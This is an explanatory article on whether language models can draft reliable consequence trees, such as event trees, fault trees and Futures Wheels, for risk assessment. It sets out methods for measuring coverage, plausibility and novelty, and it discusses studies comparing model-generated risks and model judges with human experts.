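# Can language models generate reliable consequence trees for risk assessment?

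## What a consequence tree is and what makes one reliable

A consequence tree is a branching diagram of what could follow from a starting event, such as a pipe rupture, a new law or the release of a new technology. Each branch traces one chain of events from the start to an outcome. Engineers have drawn such trees for decades to work out how an accident could unfold, and planners draw looser versions to think about social change. People now also use language models to draft these trees in minutes. How much to trust a draft depends on the kind of tree and how it will be used.

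*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides risk modeling into two parts. Scenario building lays out the causal steps from a hazard (a condition or event that can lead to harm) to the harm itself. Risk estimation then assigns a likelihood and a severity to those steps. Touzet and colleagues argue that both are needed, because estimates alone are incomplete and a decision-maker can't compare risks using only scenarios. Drawing a consequence tree is scenario building, and only some kinds of tree allow likelihoods and severities to be added afterwards.

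### Event trees, fault trees and bow-ties

An event tree starts from one initiating event and branches on whether each safeguard succeeds or fails. In an example from Touzet and colleagues, a developer releases, without sufficient safeguards, an AI model that can devise convincing phishing schemes. The analyst then asks whether someone adapts the model for attacks, whether existing defenses detect the new method, and whether the attack compromises critical infrastructure. Each set of answers leads to its own outcome, from minor disruption to a widespread power failure.

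The Bureau of Reclamation's *Event Trees* (2019), a chapter of a US government manual on dam and levee safety, gives the rules for assigning probabilities to a tree's branches. Each branch's probability is conditional on everything earlier on the path having happened, so multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of the whole path. The branches leaving a node must be mutually exclusive (no two can happen together) and collectively exhaustive (one of them must happen), so their probabilities sum to one.

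Suppose a pump overfills a fuel tank once in ten years on average, or 0.1 times a year. An alarm should sound, but it fails with probability 0.05. Staff always stop the pump in time when the alarm sounds. If it fails, an operator on rounds misses the rising level with probability 0.2.

| Path | Calculation | Events a year |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm works | 0.1 × 0.95 | 0.095 |
| Alarm fails, operator notices | 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.8 | 0.004 |
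| Alarm fails, operator misses it | 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 | 0.001 |

The three rates add up to 0.1, as they must, and the last row gives a rate of 0.001 a year, or one unprotected overfill in a thousand years. The 0.2 is the chance that the operator misses the level *given a silent alarm*. If staff rely on the alarm and miss four out of five overfills when it is silent, the rate of unprotected overfills quadruples to 0.004 a year. The Bureau of Reclamation describes conditional probabilities like this one as a standing difficulty for estimators. To judge whether erosion inside a dam will continue, they have to assume that the flaw exists and that erosion has begun, however unlikely both were.

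A fault tree runs the other way, with the analyst picking an unwanted event and working backward to its causes. An AND gate joins causes that are all necessary, and an OR gate joins causes when any one is enough. The tank spills if the pump overfills it AND the alarm is silent AND the operator misses the level; the alarm is silent if a float switch sticks OR the horn is broken. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, a NASA manual (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), recommends the fault tree when the analyst has a defined failure and wants its causes, and a forward method when the analyst has a cause and wants its effects. A full study needs both, because the fault tree keeps attention on the event that matters and the event tree helps make the search broad enough. Engineers often build a fault tree just to get the probability for one branch of an event tree. They can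 also use the fault tree to find the smallest combinations of faults that are enough to cause the failure.

A bow-tie diagram shows the causes and consequences of a loss of control in one picture, with the loss of control as the knot. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Introduction to BowTie* describes threats, preventive controls that make the loss of control less likely, consequences, and recovery controls that limit those consequences. The diagram's main use is to show people which path each control blocks.

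### The Futures Wheel

Jerome Glenn invented the Futures Wheel in 1971. In the procedure he describes in *The Futures Wheel* (2021), a group writes a trend or event in the middle of a page, asks what goes with it or what happens next, and writes the answers in a ring around it. The leader then tells the group to forget the center and ask the same question about each answer, which produces a second ring. The European Commission's workshop guide, *Futures Wheel*, adds an optional third ring and has participants circle consequences that together form a theme. The finished wheel is raw material for discussion, and Glenn warns against reading it as a statement of what will happen.

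Although these branches look like those of an event tree, several can happen at once, so their probabilities shouldn't be made to sum to one. Glenn's example starts from ever smaller and cheaper communication devices, and its first ring includes more people in communications, shops that sell the devices, and a faster and more complex daily life. All three have now happened together. Suppose a group had given them probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, which sum to 2.4. Scaling these down to sum to one would cut the 0.9 to 0.375, even though the group still thought that consequence was 90% likely.

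The Bureau of Reclamation's *Combining and Portraying Risks* explains that adding probabilities works for mutually exclusive events. For events that can coincide, the analyst also has to know how they depend on each other. The chance that at least one of the three happens is 0.994 if they are independent, but only 0.9 if the two less likely ones happen only when the likeliest does. An event tree would need a yes-or-no node for each consequence. Three consequences make eight paths and ten make 1,024, so converting a large wheel in full is impractical.

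A wheel may also not be a tree. In Glenn's example, "life more complex" appears twice in the second ring, reached by different routes, so a reader who adds up outcomes would count it twice. Some consequences loop back to the start, as when more highways bring more drivers, then more congestion, then more highways. A wheel drawn for the US National Security Agency contained both "more control" and "less control". Glenn says this contradiction could be a strength because it showed that managers could react to the same event in opposite ways. But Glenn concedes that wheels make timing and relative probability unclear, and that a group may mistake a correlation for a cause.

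### Four engineering methods

Engineers also use more structured procedures to find hazards, and researchers have tried language models on several of them.

- HAZOP (hazard and operability study): a team goes through a design part by part and applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to each intended flow or action, to find dangerous deviations.
- FMEA (failure mode and effects analysis): analysts list the ways in which each component can fail and trace the effect of each failure on the whole system.
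- STPA (system-theoretic process analysis): analysts define the losses to prevent, model who or what controls the system, identify unsafe control actions and work out how they could arise, the four steps in Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*. It covers accidents in which, as Leveson, in *STPA Handbook*, points out, no component has failed and the interaction itself is unsafe.
- HARA (hazard analysis and risk assessment): engineers, mostly in the car industry, rate each hazardous event by how severe it is, how often the situation arises and how well people could control it.

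Stamatelatos and colleagues warn users of FMEA and similar methods against "mistaking form for substance" by filling in the columns without doing the analysis. They also call it foolhardy to expect one analyst to survey a complex system alone. Both warnings apply to language models, which can produce a well-formatted FMEA table whether or not its content is right.

### Why two runs give two trees

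A language model writes a tree one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, a process called sampling. Each token affects the probabilities of those that follow, so a different token near the top of a tree can change everything below it. A run is one complete generation from a given prompt and model.

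Temperature is a setting that controls how much the draw favors the likeliest tokens. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. Say a draft has reached "the tank overflows and the fuel", and the next word is "ignites" with probability 0.6, "spreads" with 0.3 or "evaporates" with 0.1. At a temperature of 0.5 these become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At a temperature of 2 they become about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. Ten runs at temperature 1 would include the evaporation branch at least once with a probability of about 0.65; at 0.5 that falls to about 0.2. (Real models are messier, because the same branch can come up in many different words.)

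A low temperature makes runs more alike without making them more correct. Even at a temperature of zero, where the software always picks the most likely token, small numerical differences on a provider's servers can produce different text. Some providers do not let users set the temperature of their reasoning models.

Users can also change the probabilities through the prompt. A persona is a role or attitude that the prompt assigns, such as "you are a fire inspector" or "you are skeptical of this project". Like any other text in the prompt, it makes some continuations more likely than others. A fire inspector persona may lead the model to list ignition sources that it would rarely mention in response to a plain request, but it doesn't give the model any new knowledge of the plant.

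### Five tests of reliability

A consequence tree can be reliable in some senses but not others. Five tests cover what a risk assessor needs.

1. Repeatability: the same request to the same model gives a similar tree each time.
2. Causal soundness: each step really could bring about the next one, in the stated circumstances.
3. Coverage: the tree contains the important branches. In practice assessors estimate this against a reference list.
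4. Calibration: the stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events given a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. This applies only to trees with probabilities.
5. Robustness to wording: details that have no bearing on the risk, such as the user's tone or apparent opinion, leave the result unchanged.

The fuel tank example shows that a tree can have some of these properties without the others. Suppose a model returns the tree in the table above in all twenty runs, and again when the user mentions having designed the alarm. Suppose also that every link is sound and that the figures of 0.05 and 0.2 match the plant's records for ordinary days. The tree then passes on repeatability, soundness and robustness to wording, and its individual probabilities are calibrated.

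But the pump runs on its own diesel engine, so it keeps going during a power cut that silences the alarm and puts out the light over the gauge. If 2% of overfills happen during power cuts, and the operator misses nine out of ten of those, this adds 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.0018 unprotected overfills a year. The true total is then nearly three times the 0.001 in the table. Omitting this one branch makes the tree's coverage incomplete and miscalibrates the total, which is the number people would use.

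A model can also produce sound branches that change from run to run. It might give corrosion in one run, sabotage in the next and the power cut in a third. This model fails on repeatability, but its pooled runs cover more than the stable tree did. Increasing repeatability can therefore reduce coverage, and a user who lowers the temperature to get a consistent answer may lose valid branches.

### Why missing branches are hard to see

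A reviewer who knows fuel tanks can read a false branch, ask whether the step is possible and strike it out. This sometimes fails, particularly when the branch depends on a specialist fact that nobody in the room knows. A missing branch is harder to catch, because the reviewer has to think of it unprompted.

Checking the arithmetic doesn't reveal the mistake either. The rates in the table add up to 0.1 with or without the power cut, because the tree already had a branch for a silent alarm. Nobody asked what else a power cut would disable. Engineers have missed the same kind of link in practice. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, the cables for several safety systems ran close together, and a single fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) uses the case to illustrate one way experts overlook routes to disaster.

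They also report an experiment on missing branches. College students saw a fault tree of reasons why a car fails to start and estimated the share of failures each branch caused, including a branch for "all other problems". One group of 93 saw the full tree and gave "other" a share of 0.078. Another group of 29 saw a tree without the starting system, ignition and mischief branches. Their share for "other" would have been 0.468 if they had fully accounted for the missing branches, but it was 0.140. Most of the missing share went to the remaining branches, such as the battery, which rose from 0.264 to 0.432. In another study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged starting failures from all causes to be less likely.

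Expertise helped only a little. Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience on average gave "other" 0.215 when it should have received 0.441, even though they repaired the faults missing from the diagram. The groups were small, with 13 mechanics seeing the full tree and 16 the cut one.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the effect and attributed it mainly to availability: people judge a cause by how easily it comes to mind, and the branches they see in a tree come to mind most easily. Uncertainty about which category a cause belonged to could add to the effect. None of these experiments involved a language model, but a generated tree, like the cut-down diagram, looks complete and has its branches already named. Reviewers who want to find the gaps should therefore list the branches themselves before they open the model's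 tree.

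## How to measure coverage, novelty and plausibility

Reviewers who list the branches themselves before opening a model's tree also create a baseline for scoring it. But the score is meaningful only if the model and the reviewers did the same task under similar conditions and the people comparing the lists don't favor either one.

### Setting up a fair comparison

The model and the experts should work from the same description of the system, with the same boundary and date. If the engineers remember that the pump on the fuel tank has its own diesel engine, but the prompt leaves this out, the comparison mostly measures who had better information. The assessor should also choose the model, the prompt and the number of runs in advance, because picking the best of ten trees afterwards overstates the model's performance.

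Next, someone who hasn't seen a generated tree builds the reference list, meaning the risks that a good tree ought to contain.

Raters then match the two lists by meaning, since two people rarely describe a hazard in the same words. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, used a matching scale for research questions that also works well for hazards. A score of 0 means unrelated, 1 the same topic but a different question, 2 a large overlap with a different scope, and 3 a paraphrase. A 4 means that the new item is more general and contains the reference item. In the fuel tank example, if the reference item is "operator misses the level", then "nobody notices that the tank is full" scores 3 and "human error" scores 4. Ten items as broad as "human error" could match almost any reference list without helping anyone, so a 4 should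 count only if a reader can tell from the item which safeguard to check.

Stricter matching can make measured coverage much lower. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that the companies involved disclosed to US investors. With matching on 24 types of risk, 50% of the incidents were of a type that the company disclosed neither before the incident nor in its next filing. The figure fell to 42% with seven broader categories, and to 26% when any disclosed AI harm counted as a match. An assessor should therefore report coverage at more than one level of strictness.

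Raters who judge plausibility or novelty shouldn't know which items came from the model. Phrasing and layout can reveal the source even after names are removed, so someone should rewrite all the items in one plain format and shuffle them. After rating, the raters can guess where each item came from. If they do much better than chance, the blinding has failed.

A model that returns 200 hazards will probably match more of the reference list than a panel that stops at 25, so the assessor should either cap both lists at the same length or show how coverage grows with list length. Sinhahajari and colleagues gave the models a similar advantage by comparing the best of five generated questions with a single human one. If each generated question had a 20% chance of beating the human one, independently of the others, at least one of the five would win about 67% of the time. A comparison of effort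 should include the hours people spend discarding the model's bad branches as well as writing time.

### Coverage and the items only one source found

The basic measure is a fraction:

coverage = matched reference items ÷ all reference items

Suppose two runs of a model on the same plant list 40 and 36 hazards, with 30 in common. Together they list 46 different hazards. An expert panel, working separately, finds 25, and 15 of those are among the model's 46. The model's coverage of the panel's list is 15 ÷ 25, or 60%.

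The model and the panel have now found 56 different hazards between them:

| Found by | Hazards | Share of the 56 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 15 | 27% |
| Model only | 31 | 55% |
| Panel only | 10 | 18% |

The 31 hazards that only the model found are novel relative to this panel. The coverage formula gives the model no credit for them, and no penalty if they are all nonsense. Experts who didn't write the panel's list should therefore judge, blind, whether each of the 56 hazards could happen as described. This tests only plausibility, so a very unlikely hazard can still pass. A team relying on the model would have missed the ten hazards that only the panel found.

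Coverage also gives a trivial hazard the same weight as a fatal one. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a similar problem in grading AI on real tasks at Epoch AI, a research group. In October 2026 the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average, but these may have been the easier criteria. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a human had submitted it. A tree with 65% coverage could include all the obvious hazards but miss the worst ones, so it helps to report coverage of severe hazards separately.

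### Estimating what everyone missed

The overlap between the two lists gives a rough idea of how many hazards both sources missed. Ecologists use a similar method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations they can't count directly. They catch some fish, mark them, release them and catch a second batch. If 60% of the second batch carry marks, the first batch was probably about 60% of the population. Likewise, the share of hazards on the second list that also appear on the first roughly estimates the share of all hazards that the first list covers.

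The Chapman estimate turns this into a number. If one list has n1 items, the other has n2, and m items appear on both, then

estimated total = (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1

Adding the ones corrects a bias in small samples and keeps the formula usable when the lists share no hazards. For the two model runs, the formula gives 41 × 37 ÷ 31 − 1, or about 48. The runs found 46, so only two hazards appear to be missing. Comparing the model's 46 with the panel's 25 gives 47 × 26 ÷ 16 − 1, or about 75. By that estimate, the model found about 61% of the hazards, not the 96% estimated from its two runs, and about 19 are on neither list.

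The figure is low because the formula assumes that a hazard on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Repeated runs of one model violate this assumption. Suppose a plant has 80 hazards, and in any run the model has a 75% chance of listing each of 50 of them but never lists the other 30. Two runs would find about 37 or 38 hazards each, with about 28 in common, so the estimate would be about 50. More runs would make the estimate appear more precise, but it would stay near 50.

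A panel and a model can also miss the same hazards, for instance if both learned from the same textbooks, and then even 75 is too low. Matching errors can shift the estimate in either direction. If there are really 15 shared hazards, the estimate rises to 93 when raters match too strictly and find 12, and falls to 63 when they match too loosely and find 18. If ten of the hazards that only the model found are impossible, removing them lowers the estimate to about 59. An assessor should remove implausible items before calculating the estimate, and report it as a range.

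Some related methods use the number of items that have come up only once. The Chao1 formula, for example, takes the number of different items seen and adds the square of the number seen once, divided by twice the number seen twice. *Apodex Discovery* (2026), a set of research tasks for AI systems, includes a task that involved documents rather than hazards, which was to estimate how many different documents a group of sources held. With 391 documents seen, 336 of them once and 51 twice, the formula gave about 1,498. An AI system named capture–recapture in its answer but only scaled up a small sample, and it reported one hundred documents for one source. Anyone who asks a model for such an estimate should therefore check the calculation.

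Researchers have also applied these methods to language models' answers. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) explains that counting the different meanings in a few answers underestimates how many the model could give. The usual correction, the Good–Turing estimator, is unbiased but varies a great deal between samples, according to *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025). When all the samples come from one model, these methods estimate what further runs of that model would add. That helps a team decide when to stop running it, but the team needs another source to find what the model never lists.

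### Three kinds of reference list

An expert list is quick to get and can fit the exact system under study. But comparing a model's output with it measures agreement with those experts, and a different panel would have written a different list. Sinhahajari and colleagues likewise don't regard their reference questions, which they took from published papers, as the only valid ones. For each of six models, including GPT-5.5, the best of five generated questions averaged between 1.00 and 1.33 on their matching scale. The models usually found the right broad area but asked a different question, which isn't necessarily a failure. The experts should write a new list, because a published one may be in a model's training data.

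Incident records describe events that really happened, so there is no dispute about whether they were possible. To keep a model from repeating reports it has read, the assessor should turn off web search and use only incidents from after the model's training data ends. The date in an incident database can be misleading here, because an incident may have been in the news months before that date. Allmendinger and colleagues could date 1,036 of their 1,901 incidents by when the harm began, but had only the database date for the other 865.

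Incident databases also contain only harms that someone noticed, reported and made public, so slow harms such as the loss of professional skills may barely appear in them, as La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*. A tree could match these records well and still miss most slow harms. Average coverage can also hide large differences between kinds of harm. The companies that Allmendinger and colleagues studied had disclosed the risk type for 67% of system failures but for only 2% of social harms, such as damage to the information ecosystem. Lawyers and managers wrote those disclosures, but a model's tree could be just as uneven, so coverage should be reported separately for each kind of harm.

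The third option is to save a dated copy of the tree and compare it with later events. This is the cleanest test, because the model can't have read about events that haven't happened yet, but it is also the slowest. The unprotected overfill in the fuel tank example, at 0.001 a year, has about a 1% chance of happening within ten years, so its absence would be almost no evidence about whether the branch was sound. The owners might also read the tree and prevent the event by fitting a better alarm. Later events are therefore much better for finding missing branches than for showing that a branch was wrong.

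### Workers and a model judge rate workplace scenarios

La Malfa and colleagues tried to measure plausibility and novelty directly. They gave GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, descriptions of 2,078 job tasks from a US government database and asked what could go wrong if an AI agent did or supported each task. The model wrote 8,356 risk scenarios. The researchers then drew ten scenarios at random for each of ten occupations and recruited 45 workers to rate the ten for their own occupation on a five-point scale. This produced 450 sets of ratings covering about 100 scenarios. A model judge, Gemini 3 Flash, rated all 8,356.

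| Average rating out of 5 | Workers | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | 4.03 | 4.81 |
| Connection to the task | 3.94 | 4.60 |
| Usefulness | 3.70 | 3.38 |
| Originality | 2.96 | 1.80 |
| Rarity | 3.00 | 1.28 |

La Malfa and colleagues think the workers found the scenarios fairly new while the model recognized patterns from its training text. If so, both could be right, because an idea that is common on the internet can still be new to a nurse. A risk team usually cares more about what is new to its own members. But the two columns cover different sets of scenarios, so some of the gap could come from the sample. There were also no human-written scenarios for comparison, so the 4.03 shows that workers found the model's scenarios believable, but not whether they would have found a colleague's more believable.

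The researchers checked the judge by having GPT-4o rate 370 of the scenarios again. The two models rarely gave the same score, but when the researchers grouped the scores into positive, neutral and negative, the models agreed on plausibility 98.9% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two judges that each labelled a random 99% of scenarios plausible would agree about 98% of the time.

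The study also contains a small test of coverage. When La Malfa and colleagues added 222 recorded incidents and 11 failures from another study, they needed a category for geopolitical and security risks. None of the 8,356 generated scenarios belonged in it. This may be partly because each prompt covered only one job task.

### How far to trust a model as judge

Rating thousands of branches by hand is expensive. Another model can do the rating instead, and this works best when the question is narrow and the rules are written down. Allmendinger and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 sort incidents using a detailed codebook. On a sample of 100, Cohen's kappa between its labels and a human coder's was 0.92, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

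Novelty is much harder to measure. Sinhahajari and colleagues gave six models the background papers behind recent computer science research and asked each for five new research questions. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared these with the questions the original researchers had pursued. When the judges scored each question on its own, both rated GPT-5.5's best question less obvious than the researchers' in 27.2% of cases. Showing the judges the same questions side by side nearly doubled this share, to 49.1%.

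Two human experts then compared 50 pairs without knowing who wrote which question. One found the authors' question less obvious in 78% of pairs and the other in 56%. The model judges leaned the other way, with Gemini 3.1 Pro choosing GPT-5.5's question in 82% of pairs and DeepSeek V4 Pro choosing it in 52%. The experts are an unreliable standard, since they agreed with each other on only 60% of pairs. They found many of the generated questions narrow and too close to the background papers. A standard measure of text similarity didn't detect this and placed the authors' questions closer to those papers. When the judges were asked specifically about narrowness, their results were closer to the experts' view.

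The model judges in this study rated novelty higher than people did, but Gemini 3 Flash rated originality lower than the workers did. A team therefore can't correct a judge's scores by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) found a smaller gap between models and people. It tested models on 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals in August 2026. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers about which proposal was better 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for other researchers. To make the labels this consistent, Baig and colleagues had the researchers discuss their disagreements before revising their scores, and kept only the judgments the researchers were strongly confident in. A panel rating branches could do the same, although dropping the doubtful cases also makes the test easier.

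Judges may also favor their own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, call it self-preference when a model scores its own output higher than other output that people consider equal in quality. Self-preference is difficult to measure because a strong model may rank its own answers first simply because they are the best. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, addressed this by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers with the names hidden. For each answer, the researchers took the average rank from the other seven judges and subtracted the rank from the model that wrote it, which cancels out the answer's quality. All eight judges favored their own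 answers, by 1.22 places on average.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found no such preference under blind conditions. Its judges rated selections instead of written text, so they had no style to recognize. They still rated a selection higher when it was labeled "self" and lower when it was labeled "other", regardless of who had made it. Style probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) supports this, because its judges favored their own outputs more when they recognized them. The size of the effect also depends on the task. *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) found that judges favored stories from their own model family only slightly.

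None of these experiments used hazard lists. The answers in the medical study all came from models, whereas a risk team is more likely to compare a model's branches with a colleague's.

Choosing a judge from a different model family, as La Malfa and colleagues did, should reduce self-preference. It doesn't remove a broader bias toward model-written text, since Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro both preferred GPT-5.5's questions to the human ones. A team that uses a model judge should therefore have people blindly rate a random sample of the same branches, including some written by people, and compare those ratings with the judge's to see which way it is biased before using its scores for the rest.

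## Trees of social consequences compared with experts' work

A Futures Wheel about a new technology is harder to score than a list of plant hazards, because effects such as weaker family ties can't be checked against maintenance records. Researchers have mostly asked people to rate the branches. Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, had a language model and 84 people fill in wheels for the same AI products. Raters judged the model's risks wider in scope and more severe than the people's, but no more novel. For two of the three products with detailed comparisons, the raters found the model's risks less plausible than those from people working without AI. The wider scope is the result most open to doubt, because the researchers asked the model for it.

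### Earlier tools

Early tools used models to help people brainstorm. In 2023, Buçinca and colleagues presented AHA! (Anticipating Harms of AI). A user described an AI system and the ways it might misbehave, and GPT-3 then wrote short stories about people affected by that behavior, to bring out examples of harm.

In *FARSIGHT*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) add a consequence tree to the software people use to write prompts for AI applications. Someone writing a prompt for a therapy chatbot, for example, sees a warning symbol. Clicking it brings up news reports of related AI incidents and some harms suggested by a language model. Another click opens the tree, which branches from the application to its possible uses, then to the people each use could affect, and then to the harms they could suffer. The user can edit every level and add to it.

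Before building the full version of Farsight, Wang and colleagues interviewed ten people at Google who wrote such prompts. None of the six without expertise in responsible AI usually thought about harms while writing them. In a later test, 42 people became better at identifying harms on their own after using Farsight, and found it more useful than existing resources. So people seem to learn from the tree, but we can't tell from these results how many of its harms were sound or what it left out.

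Allaham and Diakopoulos (2024), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment*, did look for gaps. They collected 91,930 English-language news articles about AI, of which 17,590 mentioned negative impacts. GPT-3.5 summarized the impacts and wrote a neutral description of each technology. Four other models then generated impacts from such descriptions. Two of them, GPT-3 and the basic version of Mistral-7B, a small open model, first had extra training on impacts from the news. GPT-4 and an instruction-following version of Mistral-7B did not. The news-trained Mistral-7B wrote impacts of about the same quality as GPT-4's, and the two models without news training missed some categories of impact that the news-trained models produced.

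The design gave the news-trained models an advantage, because the categories came from the same collection of news. The prompt also asked GPT-4 for a single impact in one sentence. A model limited to one answer will usually give a typical one, so the test is weak evidence of what GPT-4 would have included in a list of thirty. News coverage is also an uneven reference list, since 64% of the articles came from the United States and India. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) later examined this problem by sorting reported impacts into seven categories of risk and comparing them across countries.

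### From a griefbot to overloaded courts

Fröhling and colleagues chose four products at different stages of development. The first was a chatbot companion, a kind of product already in wide use. The second was a soft toy that answers children's science questions, and the third was a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative using old messages. The fourth, a "death app" that would match service providers with people who want to end their lives, existed only as a concept.

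The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. In their trials, GPT-5 produced about 50% more consequences per run but cost roughly 75 times as much. The ratings below therefore apply to a model that was already behind the best ones when the study came out.

Each run used six agents. An agent in this study is just the same model with a separate prompt and its own persona: alarmed, skeptical, overwhelmed, curious, cautiously optimistic or enthusiastic about AI. (In a pilot without these attitudes, more than 90% of the final consequences were risks.) The agents never saw one another's answers. They worked through three rounds:

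1. Each agent listed what follows directly from the product.
2. It listed what follows from the product and each first-round answer together.
3. It listed "systemic" consequences of each chain, meaning effects wide enough to matter for international markets, public health, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

One griefbot branch starts with families using avatars of the dead in their daily communication. In the second round, relatives quarrel over misuse of the avatars and sue one another. By the third, the lawsuits overload the courts. In the final list, this became "Judiciary systems worldwide face overload from AI avatar litigation", which leads to delays and public distrust of legal institutions.

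The first two steps are easy to believe. The third requires enough lawsuits to slow down courts in many countries, and the branch includes no estimate of how many griefbots or family quarrels that would take. The prompts made jumps like this likely because they required the agents to state each consequence as a certainty and to finish with a large effect on society, which ruled out a branch ending in a few extra court cases.

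After the third round, each agent labeled its own consequences as risks, benefits or unclear. Three of the researchers checked the labels on the 75 consequences from one run. The agents had correctly labeled all 25 that the researchers considered risks. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, then removed duplicates. An average griefbot run produced 110 consequences, of which 58 were labeled as risks and 47 remained after duplicates were removed. For the toy, the figures were 86, 32 and 27. Each of these steps took less than two minutes and cost less than ten cents.

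The instructions for the last step were to remove only items with exactly the same meaning, so the final lists still contain overlapping items. For example, three of the 31 griefbot risks in the paper are that mental health systems will face overwhelming demand, face demand for new therapies, and be overburdened by people dependent on AI. A risk team would probably merge these into one or two entries. The number of "unique" risks therefore overstates how much the agents found.

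### How experts rated the two sets of risks

The human-written risks came from 42 people with relevant jobs and 42 laypeople. Psychologists worked on the griefbot, teachers and other education staff on the toy, and doctors and nurses on the death app. Each person filled in a wheel alone on a website. Forty-eight worked without AI, and the other 36 could ask an AI system for suggestions.

A separate group of 170 experts rated the risks the agents listed, and 120 others rated the ones humans listed. The raters were managers, designers, developers and lawyers who worked with AI, plus healthcare professionals for the griefbot and the death app. Each rater saw one risk at a time, without being told where it came from.

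Fröhling and colleagues report that the experts judged 103 of the agents' 110 risks (93%) to be systemic. Individual ratings were less one-sided. The table shows these ratings for the three products that people worked on both with and without AI. All scores except the percentages are averages out of 5.

| Product and source | Ratings of "systemic" | Likelihood | Severity | Plausibility | Novelty |
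|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy: agents | 86% | 3.79 | 3.69 | 3.81 | 2.88 |
| Toy: people alone | 68% | 3.71 | 3.44 | 4.06 | 3.11 |
| Toy: people with AI | 54% | 3.46 | 3.26 | 3.81 | 2.75 |
| Griefbot: agents | 78% | 3.71 | 3.68 | 3.86 | 2.95 |
| Griefbot: people alone | 52% | 3.12 | 3.40 | 3.57 | 2.78 |
| Griefbot: people with AI | 66% | 3.75 | 3.45 | 3.90 | 2.89 |
| Death app: agents | 78% | 3.79 | 3.78 | 3.73 | 2.88 |
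| Death app: people alone | 63% | 3.81 | 3.54 | 4.04 | 2.98 |
| Death app: people with AI | 63% | 3.69 | 3.47 | 3.59 | 2.84 |

Individual ratings are a safer guide to the gap between agents and people than counts of whole risks, which make the gap look bigger. Suppose a risk counts as systemic when a majority of 21 raters say it is. If each rater independently has a 78% chance of saying yes, the risk will almost always count as systemic. If the chance is 52%, it will count as systemic about 57% of the time. A gap of 26 percentage points between ratings therefore becomes a gap of more than 40 points between risks. The figures for whole human risks are also inconsistent. Fröhling and colleagues give the systemic share of griefbot risks that people wrote with AI help as 43% in one place and 24% in another.

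The abstract describes the human experts' risks as more likely than the agents', but the table's likelihood ratings, which combine experts and laypeople, don't show this pattern. People working alone scored about the same as the agents for the toy and the death app, and much lower for the griefbot.

The novelty scores are all close to the midpoint of 3, which means that raters on average neither agreed nor disagreed that a risk was new to them. The differences between agents and people are small enough to be due to chance. On a separate question about whether a risk was imaginative or surprising, the agents scored clearly higher than unaided people for the griefbot (3.26 against 2.71) but not for the toy (3.20 against 3.35). The workers in La Malfa and colleagues' study gave GPT-4o mini's workplace scenarios similar marks for plausibility and originality. Both studies suggest that small models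 write believable risks that are only moderately new to readers.

The agents' risks were also harder to use. Raters were asked whether they would need to understand many things before engaging with a risk, and for the toy, the agents' risks averaged 3.60, compared with 2.54 for those of people working alone. For usefulness in policymaking, the agents' griefbot risks scored 4.03, compared with 3.16 for those of people working alone. For the toy, the human risks scored slightly higher on usefulness.

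Experts listed many more risks with AI help: 23 instead of 10 for the toy, 33 instead of 17 for the griefbot and 32 instead of 7 for the death app. The share of ratings that were "systemic" rose for the griefbot, fell for the toy and stayed the same for the death app. Different people worked in the two conditions, with only six experts and six laypeople per product in each, so a few unusual participants could account for changes like these.

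### What the domain leaders rejected and added

Seven specialists, whom Fröhling and colleagues call domain leaders, reviewed risks for the toy, the griefbot and the death app in interviews. Four of them were doctoral students, so "leaders" overstates their seniority, but they had studied subjects such as mourning technology and AI in palliative care. They therefore had more relevant expertise than most of the online raters.

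The reviewers judged about 75% of the agents' risks to be systemic, although they often disagreed. The three who reviewed the griefbot put the share at 53%, 72% and 78%, and the two who reviewed the death app put it at 58% and 92%. With so few reviewers, the average depends heavily on who took part.

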